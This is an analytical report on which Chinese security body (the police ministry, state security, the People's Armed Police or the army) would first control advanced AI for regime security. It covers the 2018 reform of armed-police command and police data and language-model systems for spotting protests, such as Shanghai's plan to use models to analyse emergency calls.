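# China's internal security forces and the army: which would control advanced AI first?

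## The three security bodies, the army and what controlling AI means

China's ruling Communist Party relies on four bodies that can watch, arrest or use force against people. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police ministry. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, which also guards against political threats at home. The People's Armed Police (PAP) is a paramilitary force that handles riots, terrorism, guard duty and disasters. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the party's military and includes ground, naval, air and missile forces.

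The MPS, the MSS and the PAP work mostly inside the country, while the PLA prepares mainly for war with other states. Advanced AI could help any of them with regime security, which means keeping the party and its leader in power. For example, a model that reads millions of messages and identifies the people organising a protest would be useful to both a police chief and a general. Whether the domestic bodies would control such AI before the army does depends partly on technology and money. It also depends on who takes orders from whom, which is hard to tell from the agencies' names.

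### The police, and the cities that pay them

The MPS sits in Beijing under the State Council, China's cabinet, and supervises police bureaus in every province, city and county. Scoggins (2024), in *The Chinese Police Organization at Home and Abroad*, gives a long list of duties: besides investigating crime, the police run household registration and identity cards, direct traffic, manage demonstrations and supervise public information networks. (Scoggins worked from public documents and earlier research, since political pressure ruled out new interviews with officers.)

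Local police mostly deal with ordinary crime, but when unrest threatens, their top priority becomes controlling protests, petitioners and dissidents, which officials call "stability maintenance". The ministry's secretive Domestic Security Department handles political policing. It gathers intelligence, recruits informants and watches dissidents, and local police must help when it asks. Most of what outsiders know about the department comes from leaked documents and from people it has watched or detained.

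Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news in English, cites ministry data showing that China had over 1.2 million auxiliary police at the end of 2024. These contract workers assist regular officers and made up 46 percent of frontline police. That implies a frontline force of about 2.6 million, including roughly 1.4 million regular officers.

Wang Xiaohong has led the ministry since 2022. He ran a local police office in the city of Fuzhou in the 1990s, when Xi Jinping was party secretary there. He now also sits on the Secretariat of the party's Central Committee, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police chief meets Vietnamese counterpart* (2026). Formally, the national legislature appoints ministers on the premier's nomination, but given Wang's history with Xi, it seems very unlikely that the legislature actually chose him. The State Council appoints deputy ministers, and did so most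 recently in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

Beijing shares control of the local police with local governments, an arrangement called dual leadership. The MPS sets targets for a city's public security bureau, demands reports from it, oversees its training and occasionally sends officials to check on it, while the city government has considerable control over its budget and staffing. Scoggins writes that some officers call this having two bosses.

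The ministry and the mayor can want different things from a police bureau. Suppose the ministry wants the bureau to pay for a system that shares camera records with other provinces, while the mayor wants officers out stopping petitioners from reaching Beijing, since too many such trips can hurt a local leader's career. The bureau chief has to weigh the wishes of a distant ministry against those of the local officials who approve the payroll. The ministry also can't watch the bureau very closely, because supervision is expensive. Even provincial officials only have the resources to follow important cases, and a county station may have just five officers.

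This means that police in each city may buy their own AI systems. Scoggins cites procurement notices, collected by researchers at the online magazine ChinaFile, in which individual police bodies sought their own camera networks and software. The technology they use varies by province.

### State security, which answers upward

The MSS was formed in 1983, when the police ministry's counter-intelligence department merged with an investigation department of the party. Foreigners mostly know it for hacking, but Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, stresses that its focus was domestic from the start. Its domestic surveillance seems to concentrate on foreign nationals and people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. It also monitors dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities, perhaps because the leadership believes outsiders are backing them.

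Local state security bureaus also used to have two bosses. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved the power to appoint and oversee their officials from local party committees to the next level up within the ministry, an arrangement called vertical leadership. As a result, a city's state security chief depends on the local government much less than its police chief does. How much less is unclear, because Greitens writes only that power over appointments can affect staffing and budgets. If the leadership wanted one AI system used across the whole country, the MSS would have fewer local governments to persuade.

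The minister, Chen Yixin, was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s. Chen has publicly called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control the risks of AI, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Outsiders don't know how big the MSS is. The intelligence historian Calder Walton put it at 800,000 people, citing an anonymous FBI official, and Greitens repeats the figure without a breakdown. That would make the MSS far larger than the Soviet KGB, which had about 480,000 people at its height. But the estimate rests on that one source, with no official count to check it against, so it shows little more than that the MSS is very large. It's also unclear whether the figure includes the local bureaus.

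### Two armed forces under one commission

Many Chinese police officers don't regularly carry guns, so the PAP, founded in 1982, handles large riots, violent suspects and counterterrorism. The MPS and the military used to share control of it, but since 1 January 2018 it has answered to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs and which also commands the PLA. In *China's Other Army*, Wuthnow (2019) called the restructuring of those years the most profound since the force began.

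The PAP and the PLA share a commander-in-chief but have separate organisations below that level. DW's *Chinese Communist Party controls paramilitary police* (2017) reports that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, wrote at the time that the PAP would stay separate from the PLA. Scoggins writes, less precisely, that the PAP came under the PLA's command.

Published estimates of the PAP's size differ by more than a factor of two. Scoggins gives up to 1.5 million. DW gives 660,000, Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese People's Armed Police in a Time of Armed Forces Restructuring* gives the same number as the last reported figure, and the CIA's *Field Listing* estimates 600,000 to 650,000 for 2023. The reason for the gap is unknown. Scoggins cites no source for the higher number. It may rest on a broader count, since the same passage mentions guards for borders, forests and gold mines, but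 this is a guess. The lower range looks safer, though the three publications that support it may all rely on one original figure.

The CIA estimates that the PLA has about 2 million active troops, half of them in the ground forces. It has no single commander below the CMC. After purges, the CMC's only members were Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

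| Body | Main task | Rough size | Who appoints the head | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | Policing, public order, political policing | About 2.6 million frontline staff, including 1.2 million auxiliaries | National legislature, on the premier's nomination | State Council and Central Political-Legal Commission; local bureaus also answer to local governments |
| MSS | Counter-espionage, foreign intelligence, political security | Unknown; one weak estimate of 800,000 | National legislature, on the premier's nomination | State Council and Central Political-Legal Commission; local bureaus answer mainly to the ministry |
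| PAP | Riots, terrorism, guard duty, disasters | 600,000 to 660,000; one figure of up to 1.5 million | CMC | CMC |
| PLA | War, and armed backing for the party | About 2 million active troops | No separate commander; Xi leads it as CMC chairman | CMC |

### The party bodies on top

The MPS and the MSS are state ministries, but the party oversees them through its Central Political-Legal Commission, which also oversees the justice ministry, the courts and the prosecutors. The commission's head is Chen Wenqing, who ran the MSS before Chen Yixin. Each lower level of government has its own political-legal commission. The PAP is outside this system. *A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) excludes the PAP from its data on civilian security agencies because the PAP is solely under the CMC.

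That leaves a gap between the civilian and armed sides. On paper, a police chief and a PAP commander in the same province may have no common superior below the top leadership in Beijing. The party set up the Central National Security Commission in 2014 to try to close this gap, and Xi chaired its first meeting. The commission advises the leadership on security, coordinates strategy across agencies and handles crises arising from internal or external threats. Provinces, cities and counties have their own versions under the local party secretary. But the central commission's full membership and internal structure are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it could settle a dispute between, say, the police and the army over data or computing power.

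### Use, custody and command

Chinese police have had AI for years, if AI includes face recognition. Tools of that sort do a single task. A camera system matches a face against a list. Alert software, which police leaders have been paying for more recently, is supposed to notify officers when persons of interest gather in the same hotel or when one of them buys a train ticket to Beijing. (Scoggins cautions that little is known about how well these alerts work or how widely police use them.)

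In this report, advanced AI means general-purpose models at or near the best available, which can read a case file, write software or plan an operation without anyone rebuilding them for each job. A lead in single-task tools doesn't necessarily give an agency a lead in advanced AI. A bureau with ten thousand cameras may have no chips that could run a large model and no staff who could adapt one.

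Control also comes in degrees. A body has *use* of an AI system if its people can run it. It has *custody* if it holds the model, the data and the chips, and can keep them running without another body's permission. It has *command* if it directs the force that acts on the system's output.

Imagine a city police bureau that rents a company's model. Officers send petitions, hotel records and chat messages to the company's data centre, and one morning the model flags that several thousand unpaid workers plan to gather at city hall and that the gathering may turn violent. The bureau plainly has use. It doesn't have custody, because the model and the chips belong to the company, which could cut off the service, alter the model or receive an order from higher up to do either. Nor does it have command where the crowd is concerned: local police don't handle large riots, and the PAP, which does, answers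 to the CMC. (The bureau can still send its own officers to knock on the organisers' doors that same morning. For a good deal of political policing, that may be all the force anyone needs.)

Helping companies obtain AI chips does not by itself give a security body custody of the chips. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that an MSS working group under Chen Yixin has been helping Chinese companies acquire advanced AI chips and smuggle them into the country. If the chips then sit in the companies' data centres, the ministry has earned some gratitude and probably some influence, but it has custody only if it can run models on the chips without asking.

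The question is which body will first reach each degree of control over advanced AI for regime security, and especially whether the MPS, the MSS or the PAP will gain custody and command before the PLA does. Use alone is a low bar because anyone with an account would meet it. The PAP is hard to classify because it does police work under military command. If the CMC gave the PAP its own model, that could count as control by either the internal security forces or the army.

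### Why the police might come first, and why the army might

The argument for the police starts from their daily work, which already gives them the records a model would need for domestic control. Their databases let officers trace a person's hotel stays, train and air travel, and even internet use. An army has little reason to track civilian travel. A general-purpose model is most useful to an organization that has such records to feed it and officers to act on its output, and the police have both.

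The leadership's view of threats also favours the police. Greitens and colleagues observe that the leadership sees many of its most urgent dangers as domestic, or as foreign attempts to stir up trouble at home. It therefore gives police, paramilitary and secret police agencies a comparatively large role, and leans towards surveillance tools that were developed in internal security work. All of this makes early use of advanced AI by the police very plausible. It is weaker evidence that they would have custody of it, because holding data doesn't give them chips, and a city bureau under dual leadership is far from being a single national owner.

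The argument for the army is that the PLA has the research institutes and secure computing to build or host a frontier model in its own facilities, without a company in between, and has more force than anyone else. The CMC also commands the PAP, so the riot troops are already under the same command as the army. If a model became so valuable that the leader wanted soldiers guarding it, the CMC would be an obvious place to put it.

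The claim about force is well supported, since the PLA has some 2 million troops and the PAP is under the same commission. The technical claim needs more support, and evidence from hacking, a related skill, suggests the opposite. Analysts cited by Greitens judge that hacking groups with ties to the MSS have likely overtaken the PLA's in sophistication and breadth. The army's leadership is also unsettled. Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many of its senior posts in August 2026, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). That could slow the PLA's adoption of a difficult new technology, or it could leave Xi freer to give the technology to whichever body he likes.

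## Who can order out the People's Armed Police since 2018

Until 1 January 2018, provincial leaders who were losing control of a crowd could order out the local People's Armed Police (PAP). They now have to request its deployment, because the Central Military Commission (CMC) decides who may send it out. The Ministry of Public Security is no longer in the PAP's chain of command. The PAP still does much the same work in the same cities.

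### Two sets of superiors

When China's leaders founded the PAP in 1982, they made it part of the police system and gave local authorities a lot of freedom in using it. Wuthnow (2022) explains in *Who Commands the Gun?* that Deng Xiaoping thought Mao had centralised too much power over the PAP's predecessor. Later leaders took that freedom back in stages.

The State Council and the CMC set out the shared system in a joint decision (State Council 1995). The State Council was responsible for the PAP's daily tasks, size and funding, and the CMC for its organisation, officers, training and political work. Both lists of responsibilities also included "command". For police work, PAP headquarters took orders from the MPS, and each unit below it answered to the police department at its own level. The minister of public security was also the PAP's first political commissar, a senior party post in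 the force. Police chiefs in provinces and cities held the same post in their local PAP units, so they already helped to lead the units they called on.

In a riot or a disaster, a province's party committee and government could send PAP units anywhere inside the province. Sending units across a provincial border required approval from the party's Central Committee, the State Council and the CMC. A further directive in 1997 set limits for each level of government. Beijing never published it, but the scholar Murray Scot Tanner found traces of it in local emergency plans. Under one of those plans, a city government could call out a squadron of fewer than 100 people, and the provincial police department could call out a group of fewer than 300. Anything larger, up to 1,000, needed approval from the provincial party committee and government.

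Wuthnow lists cases from the 1990s and 2000s in which local officials used armed police to collect taxes, enforce the one-child policy and seize land illegally. In December 2005, after a land dispute in Shanwei, in the southern province of Guangdong, armed police killed more than a dozen villagers. A professor at the PAP's academy complained that local governments often summoned units with only a spoken request. A 2009 law tightened the rules and discouraged the use of armed police in minor disputes, but local officials could still call them out.

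### The change of 2018

The party announced the new system on 27 December 2017, five days before it took effect. According to Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017), the PAP would no longer be listed under the State Council. Zhao (2017), in *Command of Armed Police Force to be unified*, writes that units take orders from PAP headquarters, which takes orders from the CMC. Police officials lost their seats on the party committees inside the PAP, and the military took control of its operations, budget and size.

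On 21 March 2018 the government announced that the People's Armed Police (PAP) would lose most of its side branches. Its firefighters and forestry troops went to the Ministry of Emergency Management, a branch called the Guards Force went to the Ministry of Public Security, and its border troops also left. The coast guard joined the PAP that year.

The PAP's funding helps show how the two changes fit together. In China Brief's *Corralling the People's Armed Police*, the researcher Adrian Zenz found from Chinese budget tables that the central government covered about 73 percent of PAP spending in 2016. Local governments' PAP spending went mostly to firefighting and border defence. In Kashgar, a city in the Xinjiang region with a heavy armed police presence, firefighting took 98 percent of the city's own PAP spending. Zenz infers that the central government was already paying for nearly all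 of the domestic security troops, who deal with riots. After March 2018 those troops made up most of the PAP, and the central government commanded them as well as paying for them.

In the same article, Zenz starts from an estimate that the PAP had 1.5 million people, of whom only about 800,000 were domestic security troops. The highest published figure therefore probably includes firefighters, border troops and others who have since left the force. Estimates made after the reform are much lower. Liu gives 400,000 in *China’s armed police sees leadership overhaul under reform*, and Wuthnow gives more than 500,000.

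### What happens when a city faces a riot

If the planned gathering of several thousand unpaid workers at city hall turned violent, the city's own police would go in first. They still answer to local government, and they are better equipped than they were in the PAP's early years. If they couldn't cope, the next steps would follow the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the People's Armed Police* (2020), which turned the 2018 reform into permanent rules.

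Under Article 11, any government from the county level up, including a city government, can request PAP help with terrorism, disaster relief, security at major events and "social security emergencies", a category that covers riots. Central government bodies can also request help, and the Ministry of Public Security now does so on the same footing as other ministries, such as the one that fights forest fires.

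Different levels of government request PAP help through different channels, which Wuthnow pieced together from published emergency plans. In the city of Anyang, officials who need help after an earthquake apply to the local PAP detachment. In Shaanxi province, leaders facing a forest fire apply to the PAP's provincial contingent. Central ministries apply through the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Wuthnow found no direct channel for counties, which presumably have to pass their requests up to the city or province.

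Someone in the military chain of command then has to approve the request. Outsiders don't know who, because Article 12 leaves the approval powers and procedures to the CMC, which hasn't published them. One county's emergency plan mentions a set of interim rules on the PAP's authority to approve troop movements. The title of those rules suggests that some PAP commanders can approve deployments themselves, but it doesn't specify which commanders or how many troops they can move. Some of the Chinese military contacts whom Wuthnow interviewed in 2019 speculated that requests might have to go all the way to PAP headquarters or the CMC, in which case a mayor could wait overnight for an answer.

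Once the troops arrive, their officers join a command post set up by the city. Article 13 places them under the leadership of that post but also requires them to follow CMC rules, and Article 14 lets local officials give them "operational guidance". So the mayor can presumably tell them which building matters most. Wuthnow found no answer in the law or the plans to whether the police chief can order them to charge the crowd or shoot, or to how long a city may keep the troops before it has to ask again.

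The troops' own powers are clearer. They can block roads, guard important buildings and break up crowds. They can also detain people who are committing crimes if the commander on the spot approves, but must hand them over to the police, state security or another body with jurisdiction. These civilian agencies keep the prisoners and the case files, while the PAP supplies force for a few hours or days.

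If a crisis is serious enough to involve the PLA, the CMC can put both the PLA and the armed police under one of the PLA's five regional theatre commands. In July 2021, armed police worked under the Central Theatre Command in a similar arrangement during floods in Zhengzhou. That was a rescue operation, but the law also covers joint operations to maintain stability.

### The emergency clause

Under the second paragraph of Article 12, the PAP must act without waiting for approval, and report at the same time, when it meets a major disaster, a dangerous situation, a violent terrorist incident or a similar emergency that seriously threatens public safety.

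That list does not include riots. Elsewhere the law lists "social security emergencies" and terrorism as separate tasks, so the drafters could easily have named both here. A riot in which people are dying would probably still count as a similar emergency. Thousands of workers blocking a road probably wouldn't, but the wording is loose enough that nobody outside the system can be sure.

The clause was a late addition. The official gazette version of the law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国人民武装警察法* (2020), includes reports from the committee that revised it. According to these reports, an unnamed government department pointed out that the draft covered only ordinary deployments, not emergencies in which the PAP has to move at once. Some legislators also wanted a clearer procedure for requests, because local governments need the force's help with many things. The committee accepted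 both points and based the new wording on existing, unpublished party and CMC documents.

The clause gives discretion to the PAP commander and doesn't restore any of local officials' old power. A mayor can insist that the situation is desperate, but the commander decides whether to move first and report while moving. A careful officer with patchy information may well prefer to refer the request to the CMC, since asking is unlikely to get him into trouble.

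### How well the new system works

Wuthnow's study is the best public evidence on this, but it is limited. He read about two dozen emergency plans, nearly all from after the 2020 law, out of what are probably thousands, and he warns that they may not be typical. The plans cover earthquakes, fires, oil spills and train crashes. None deals specifically with unrest, so readers can only infer by analogy what would happen in a riot.

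The plans differ in how they include the PAP. In Xing'an county, the local PAP squadron has a representative on the emergency committee. Fengjie county includes its PAP battalion in the coordination system, while officials in Xiuwen county wrote only that they could use the PAP under "relevant guidelines". Most plans are also vague about when to call for help, with phrases like "in times of necessity". Shanghai's plan for railway accidents is a rare exception because it ties the PAP's involvement to measures such as the number of deaths. Three deaths would normally be too few, while eleven would put the accident in the top category. A similar rule would be much harder to write for protests, because the aim is to act before anyone dies.

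Wuthnow concludes that centralisation could slow the response to emergencies. Requests may wait for approval, and local leaders may put off making them because requesting soldiers would show Beijing that they have lost control. The police and the PAP may also disagree about tactics or about who pays. He expects these problems to be worst in small crises and in the first hours of big ones, before the top leadership takes an interest. This is a prediction, and he doesn't compare response times before and after 2018 or give a case in which the new procedure allowed a riot to escalate. He also finds that the PAP's role on the ground has changed very little.

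If he is right about delays, early warning becomes more valuable to a city, because officials who learn on Monday about a gathering on Friday have four days to get an answer from the PAP before it starts.

### Why the leadership did it

The official reason is party control. Xinhua's *Transfer of command over armed police consistent with constitution* (2017) summarises a *People's Daily* commentary which argued that the constitution gives the CMC command of the country's armed forces and that the PAP has always been one of them. Wang Ning, then the PAP's commander, was more direct when he presented the draft law to legislators in April 2020. He told them the law had to ensure that the force would resolutely obey the Central Committee, the CMC and Chairman Xi. He also quoted Xi's description of the PAP's role, which includes protecting political security and especially the security of the regime.

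Wang also gave a military reason, saying Xi wanted the PAP to fit more quickly into the armed forces' system for joint operations. The PAP has adopted this goal. Its Command College, which has taught more than 80 percent of the force's middle and senior commanders, advertises itself as a hub for training officers in joint operations in its recruitment brochure, *招聘宣传手册* (2025). The brochure also describes the PAP as a backbone of political security.

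Outside analysts add that Beijing wanted to stop local leaders from using armed units for their own ends. Chinese officials haven't said this so bluntly in public, although the *People's Daily* commentary did mention structural obstacles and "prominent" problems in the force. The history of tax collection and land grabs makes this reason easy to believe. 林 (2020), in *武警改革對習近平鞏固政權之探討*, an article in Taiwan's military police journal, goes further and treats the reform, along with the removal of PAP commanders from older networks, as part of Xi's effort to secure his personal power. The journal isn't a neutral observer of Xi, but Wang's speech, which promised obedience to Xi by title, supports much the same interpretation.

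### Bo Xilai, Zhou Yongkang and the armed police in Chengdu

The usual example of a local leader misusing the PAP comes from February 2012. Wang Lijun, the former police chief of Chongqing, had fallen out with Bo Xilai, the city's party chief. Wang fled with damaging information about Bo to the US consulate in Chengdu, in neighbouring Sichuan province, and armed police then went to Chengdu.

Those facts are fairly solid, but it's less certain who sent the armed police. Wuthnow writes that Bo mobilised PAP units to seize Wang, and Zenz also treats this as established. Neither cites a written order or a court finding. The journalist Viola Zhou writes in *Why China’s armed police will now only take orders from Xi* that Bo "reportedly" deployed them, which seems like the right level of caution.

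Suppose that Bo did send them. If they came from Chongqing, and he acted without Beijing's approval, he broke a rule that already existed, because the 1995 decision required central approval for any move across a provincial border. The trouble then wasn't a gap in the rules. Units that took their everyday orders from local officials had apparently obeyed a local leader when the rules told them not to, and a new chain of command is a sensible answer to that. (Under the same decision, Wang's old job had made him first political commissar of Chongqing's armed police, so he may have been running from his own former unit.)

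The evidence about Zhou Yongkang is much weaker. He headed the Central Political-Legal Commission at the time, which put him above the ministry that shared command of the PAP. Chinese and foreign media alleged that he and Bo had each built a power base inside the force. A Jamestown Foundation article on the PAP describes the 2009 law, passed before the Bo affair, as an attempt by Hu Jintao's administration to limit Zhou's power. In March 2012 rumours spread online that Zhou had used armed police in an attempted coup in Beijing, but no evidence of a coup has become public. Courts later sentenced Zhou and Bo to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and other crimes, but not for misusing the PAP.

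The episode probably made the leadership more nervous about the PAP, but it can't fully explain the reform. Wuthnow doubts that Xi felt an immediate threat, because the reform came years after he took power.

### The units that would matter in a crisis

The provincial contingents matter most for keeping the regime in power from day to day. Every province has one, with smaller detachments in its cities and squadrons in many counties. Some troops guard government compounds and prisons, while others form mobile detachments that can travel within the province. The contingents are usually the first armed police to reach a riot, and they are the units local leaders used to command.

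In Xinjiang and Tibet, the PAP takes part in daily policing as well as responding to emergencies. Zenz estimates very roughly that Xinjiang alone had between 80,000 and 160,000 domestic security troops. The reform formally separates soldiers from police, although they work together all the time in these regions. Zenz expected the separation to cause problems, since a system built around orders from above makes it harder for neighbouring units to cooperate.

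The PAP also has two national mobile contingents, which Beijing can send across provincial borders. They replaced 14 divisions that the PLA had handed to the PAP in the 1990s, with their artillery and armour, as a reserve for large disturbances and martial law. Local leaders never controlled those divisions. Wuthnow found no mention of the new contingents in the emergency plans he read, and he presumes that only central ministries can request them.

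Beijing has its own contingent of the People's Armed Police. In 1995 the government gave it and 13 others, including those of neighboring Tianjin and Hebei, a higher rank than the rest because they were larger or had heavier duties. The first of the two mobile contingents has its headquarters in Shijiazhuang, Hebei, a few hours by road from Beijing. These are the armed police that would matter most in a struggle over who rules China, and since 2018 no civilian official has had any formal power to move them.

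### Which side the PAP is on

Because the PAP does police work under military command, it's hard to separate "the security forces" from "the army". If the PAP were the first of the four bodies to get a powerful AI system for controlling unrest, a domestic force would use the system, but the CMC would command that force. The CMC would very likely have custody of the system too, since it also controls the PAP's budget and organisation. It therefore makes most sense to count such a system as under military control.

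The PAP would still need the police for information. Under Article 32 of the law, central and local governments must share intelligence with the PAP, including information on public order. The Chinese text says they may do so by linking their networks and databases, while the official English translation says "shall". Police records can therefore legally enter a system that the military runs. The number of governments that have linked their systems isn't public.

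The reform weakened the MPS by making it apply to the military for help when a crowd is too big for its own officers. Zenz expected local officials to lean more on regular police as a result. The ministry seems to be preparing for something similar. Its note on a draft revision of the police law, *关于《中华人民共和国人民警察法（修订草案稿）》的起草说明*, lists new provisions on how to deploy regular officers. A police chief who can't count on the PAP also has more reason to pay for software that finds the organisers before the crowd forms. Losing the riot troops may therefore have increased police demand for AI, though this is a guess about motives.

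As chairman of the CMC, Xi can send the PAP into a city without asking the minister of public security, but the minister cannot send it anywhere unless the military agrees.

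## How police data becomes a warning about a person or a crowd

To give a city police chief a few days' warning of a protest, police have to collect records of what people do, work out whom each record belongs to, join records from different databases, judge which people or places look risky, and send an officer to check. Chinese police were doing all of this before they had large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. These models mainly help police read the records and judge risk.

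Much of the public evidence comes from documents in which police bureaus describe what they want to buy, so it's often easier to tell what a bureau hopes for than what it has.

### Collecting the records

Beihai, a coastal city of fewer than two million people, has a system that takes in 3,122 camera feeds and can process 7.7 million biometric images a day, presumably mostly faces. The city's police bureau wants to raise those figures to 9,322 feeds and 24.5 million images, according to its requirements for a maintenance contract, *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目*. At full capacity, that would be about 13 images a day for every resident. Most of the new feeds would come from checkpoints that help reconstruct people's routes. The bureau cites both operational needs and an assessment by the regional police department, so it may be expanding the system partly to pass an inspection.

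Identity checks produce fewer but more useful records. Wang writes in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), a New York Times report, that people in China have to use their national ID to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy. Wang also reports that in 2024 the state-owned company SDIC Intelligence won a $2 million deal to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists.

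Police also store data from social media. In *2024年常州市金坛区智慧版技防城建设项目*, a contract for servers and other equipment, the Jintan branch of the Changzhou police (2024) bought extra storage for data from WeChat, China's main messaging app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The storage order doesn't show whether the data are private messages, public posts or account details.

People also give the authorities information directly. Callers to 110, the police emergency number, explain in their own words what is wrong. If a building firm hasn't paid its workers, some will probably ring 110 well before several thousand turn up at city hall. Grid workers, who are paid community workers, also use an app to report on the neighbourhoods they watch, according to a 2026 article on surveillance patents by the China Media Project, a research group.

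### From a record to a person

Police can easily match a hotel booking to a person if it includes an ID number. Matching a face is harder because software can only estimate how similar two pictures are, so someone has to set a threshold for what counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more correct matches but also more false ones. In June 2026, the Pudong branch of the Shanghai police invited bids for a "digital early-warning and control system" with a budget of 16.5 million yuan. Officers would enter a photo and set a similarity threshold, and the software would download every match above it, with names and locations.

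Police also need to recognise the same person across databases that record different details. NetAskari (2025), in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, describes a method from a 2018 handbook on police data published by Tsinghua University. The method gives each person a single code, which a computer calculates from several identifiers. Even someone without a national ID number can have a code, and searching for one code is quicker than searching for a name, a phone number and a passport.

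The next step is to join the databases. Pudong wants to do this with a knowledge graph, a network that links people, addresses, companies, objects and cases. An officer could start with one unpaid worker, follow a link to the building firm, and from there find everyone else who has complained about it.

This takes a lot of dull preparation, even in Shanghai, one of China's richest cities. In July 2026 its municipal police offered 3.5 million yuan for a year's work turning data they had already gathered into clean, standard databases. Pudong's police also want robotic process automation, software that clicks through other programs as a person would, for many of their searches. Programmers often resort to this when the underlying systems don't connect, which would fit with how divided the police bureaus are.

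### From a person to an alert

The simplest way to judge risk is a rule, such as "alert us when this man buys a train ticket to Beijing". A points system assigns points to several signs and raises an alert when the total passes a set level. A model trained on past cases identifies which combinations of signs tend to come before trouble.

Pudong's planned system would have warning models for places that generate many emergency calls, for events such as disputes, threats, and incidents involving schools or hospitals, and for knives, petrol and explosives. For crowds, the police want software that checks whether members of a group have visited sensitive locations or gathered together. The software seems to start with a group that officers have already identified, so it would help them follow known petitioners but might miss a protest by strangers.

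An alert would then become a task for a particular officer, who would have to accept it, deal with it and report back. Superiors could reject the report and make the officer start again. The system would also count overdue tasks, so officers couldn't ignore alerts just because they looked silly. Bids were due on 20 July 2026 and the supplier has seven months from signing, so the full system is unlikely to be running before 2027.

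### Golden Shield, smart policing and Xinjiang

The MPS began planning the Golden Shield project in the late 1990s. The project connected police stations to a national network and moved paper records, such as household registration, into databases. Around 2012 the ministry turned to big-data analysis, according to NetAskari, and in 2017 it made a major effort to get the results to ordinary officers. The ministry called this "smart policing".

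The 2018 handbook includes screenshots of an application that police in Hunan province used. An officer with a login could see hotel check-ins as they happened, train and air journeys, call records and bank records, all without a court order. The officer could also get a warning when a "high risk" person arrived in the area. An overview page showed how many ex-convicts, drug addicts and people from ethnic minorities lived in the district. NetAskari's writers, who used to work as journalists in China, say that police in sensitive regions sometimes located them surprisingly fast. But they also say many officers lacked the training to enter data properly, which for years was one of the system's main weaknesses.

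The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform for its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones with details that officers entered, including blood types. It flagged people for using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours, or having a phone that dropped off the network. An officer then received instructions through the app to investigate and report back.

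Much of the logic seems to have been simple. For example, the app could prompt an officer to investigate someone driving a car registered to another person. According to a bulletin in the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which in practice meant internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

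These figures show that the system was working, in the sense that its alerts led to detentions. They don't show that it was accurate, because nobody knows how many of those people had planned anything. Crude alerts were enough in Xinjiang because officials were willing to lock up nearly two-thirds of the people the platform flagged. A police force that can't do that needs its warnings to be right more often. (The company that developed the app belonged to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, so a supplier to the army was already building AI for the police.)

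### What Shanghai wants from language models

The clearest public description of how police would use a language model is a Shanghai police specification for an "AI + all police incidents" system. It is undated, but it cites a national standard from 2021, and its plans for "agents" built on large models suggest that it was written in 2025 or 2026. An agent here is a small program that gives a language model one job, such as spotting threats of revenge.

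The main input is the written record of every 110 call, along with other police data. Speech software would turn calls into text as people talk and separate the caller's words from the operator's.

The agents would then label each record. The police want eight agents for risky events and eight for potentially risky people. Their planned instructions for the model cover workers demanding wages, people threatening revenge, heavy drinkers, gamblers, old people without help, teenagers who might become a problem, and residents who haven't registered with the police. Other agents would search the past 180 days for repeat calls by the same person or about the same place, and identify calls about the same dispute. The system would also look for words that suddenly become common in calls, without a preset list.

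The system would then give points for how often someone appears in the records, what they did, why, and what sort of person they are, and compare the total with thresholds that the police set. It would produce a risk profile of a person, a place or a word. The municipal police would send the profile to the district bureau, which would check it and deal with it. They want at least 1,000 analyses a day.

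Suppose three workers from one building site ring 110 in the same week. The first says the boss owes him two months' pay. The second complains that a foreman has locked the dormitory. The third says that if nobody sorts this out, they'll all go and see the mayor. A search for the word "protest" would find none of these calls, and an older program that counted calls per address would find three unremarkable complaints. A language model could recognise that the calls are about one dispute and that the third caller is describing a plan to gather. The Shanghai police say they want the model to pick up moods and risks that people express only indirectly.

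The model would also make it much easier to add new kinds of suspect. An officer could describe a type of risk in plain language, have the system draft a rule, then test the rule on a few records and correct it. In a system built on fixed rules, a programmer would have to write and revise the rule. If the leadership became worried about people who had lost money in a failed bank, police could start searching for them the same day.

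This work needs general-purpose AI, but probably some way short of the most advanced. The police specify a large model with at least 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and a smaller one with 7 billion, trained on examples the large model has labelled. The large model only has to take in about ten incident records at once, which is modest by 2026 standards. It should handle ten requests a second, or 864,000 a day, presumably far more than the number of calls Shanghai gets.

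The whole system has to run inside the municipal police's own network. That would move the police part of the way from using the system to having custody of it, because a company couldn't cut them off just by switching off a remote service. They would still depend on the supplier's engineers to monitor and repair the system and install security fixes.

In the specification, the police set targets for speed, reliability and speech recognition, which must be at least 92 percent accurate, but they set no target for the accuracy of risk labels. A supplier could therefore meet every target with a system that often sends officers to the wrong people.

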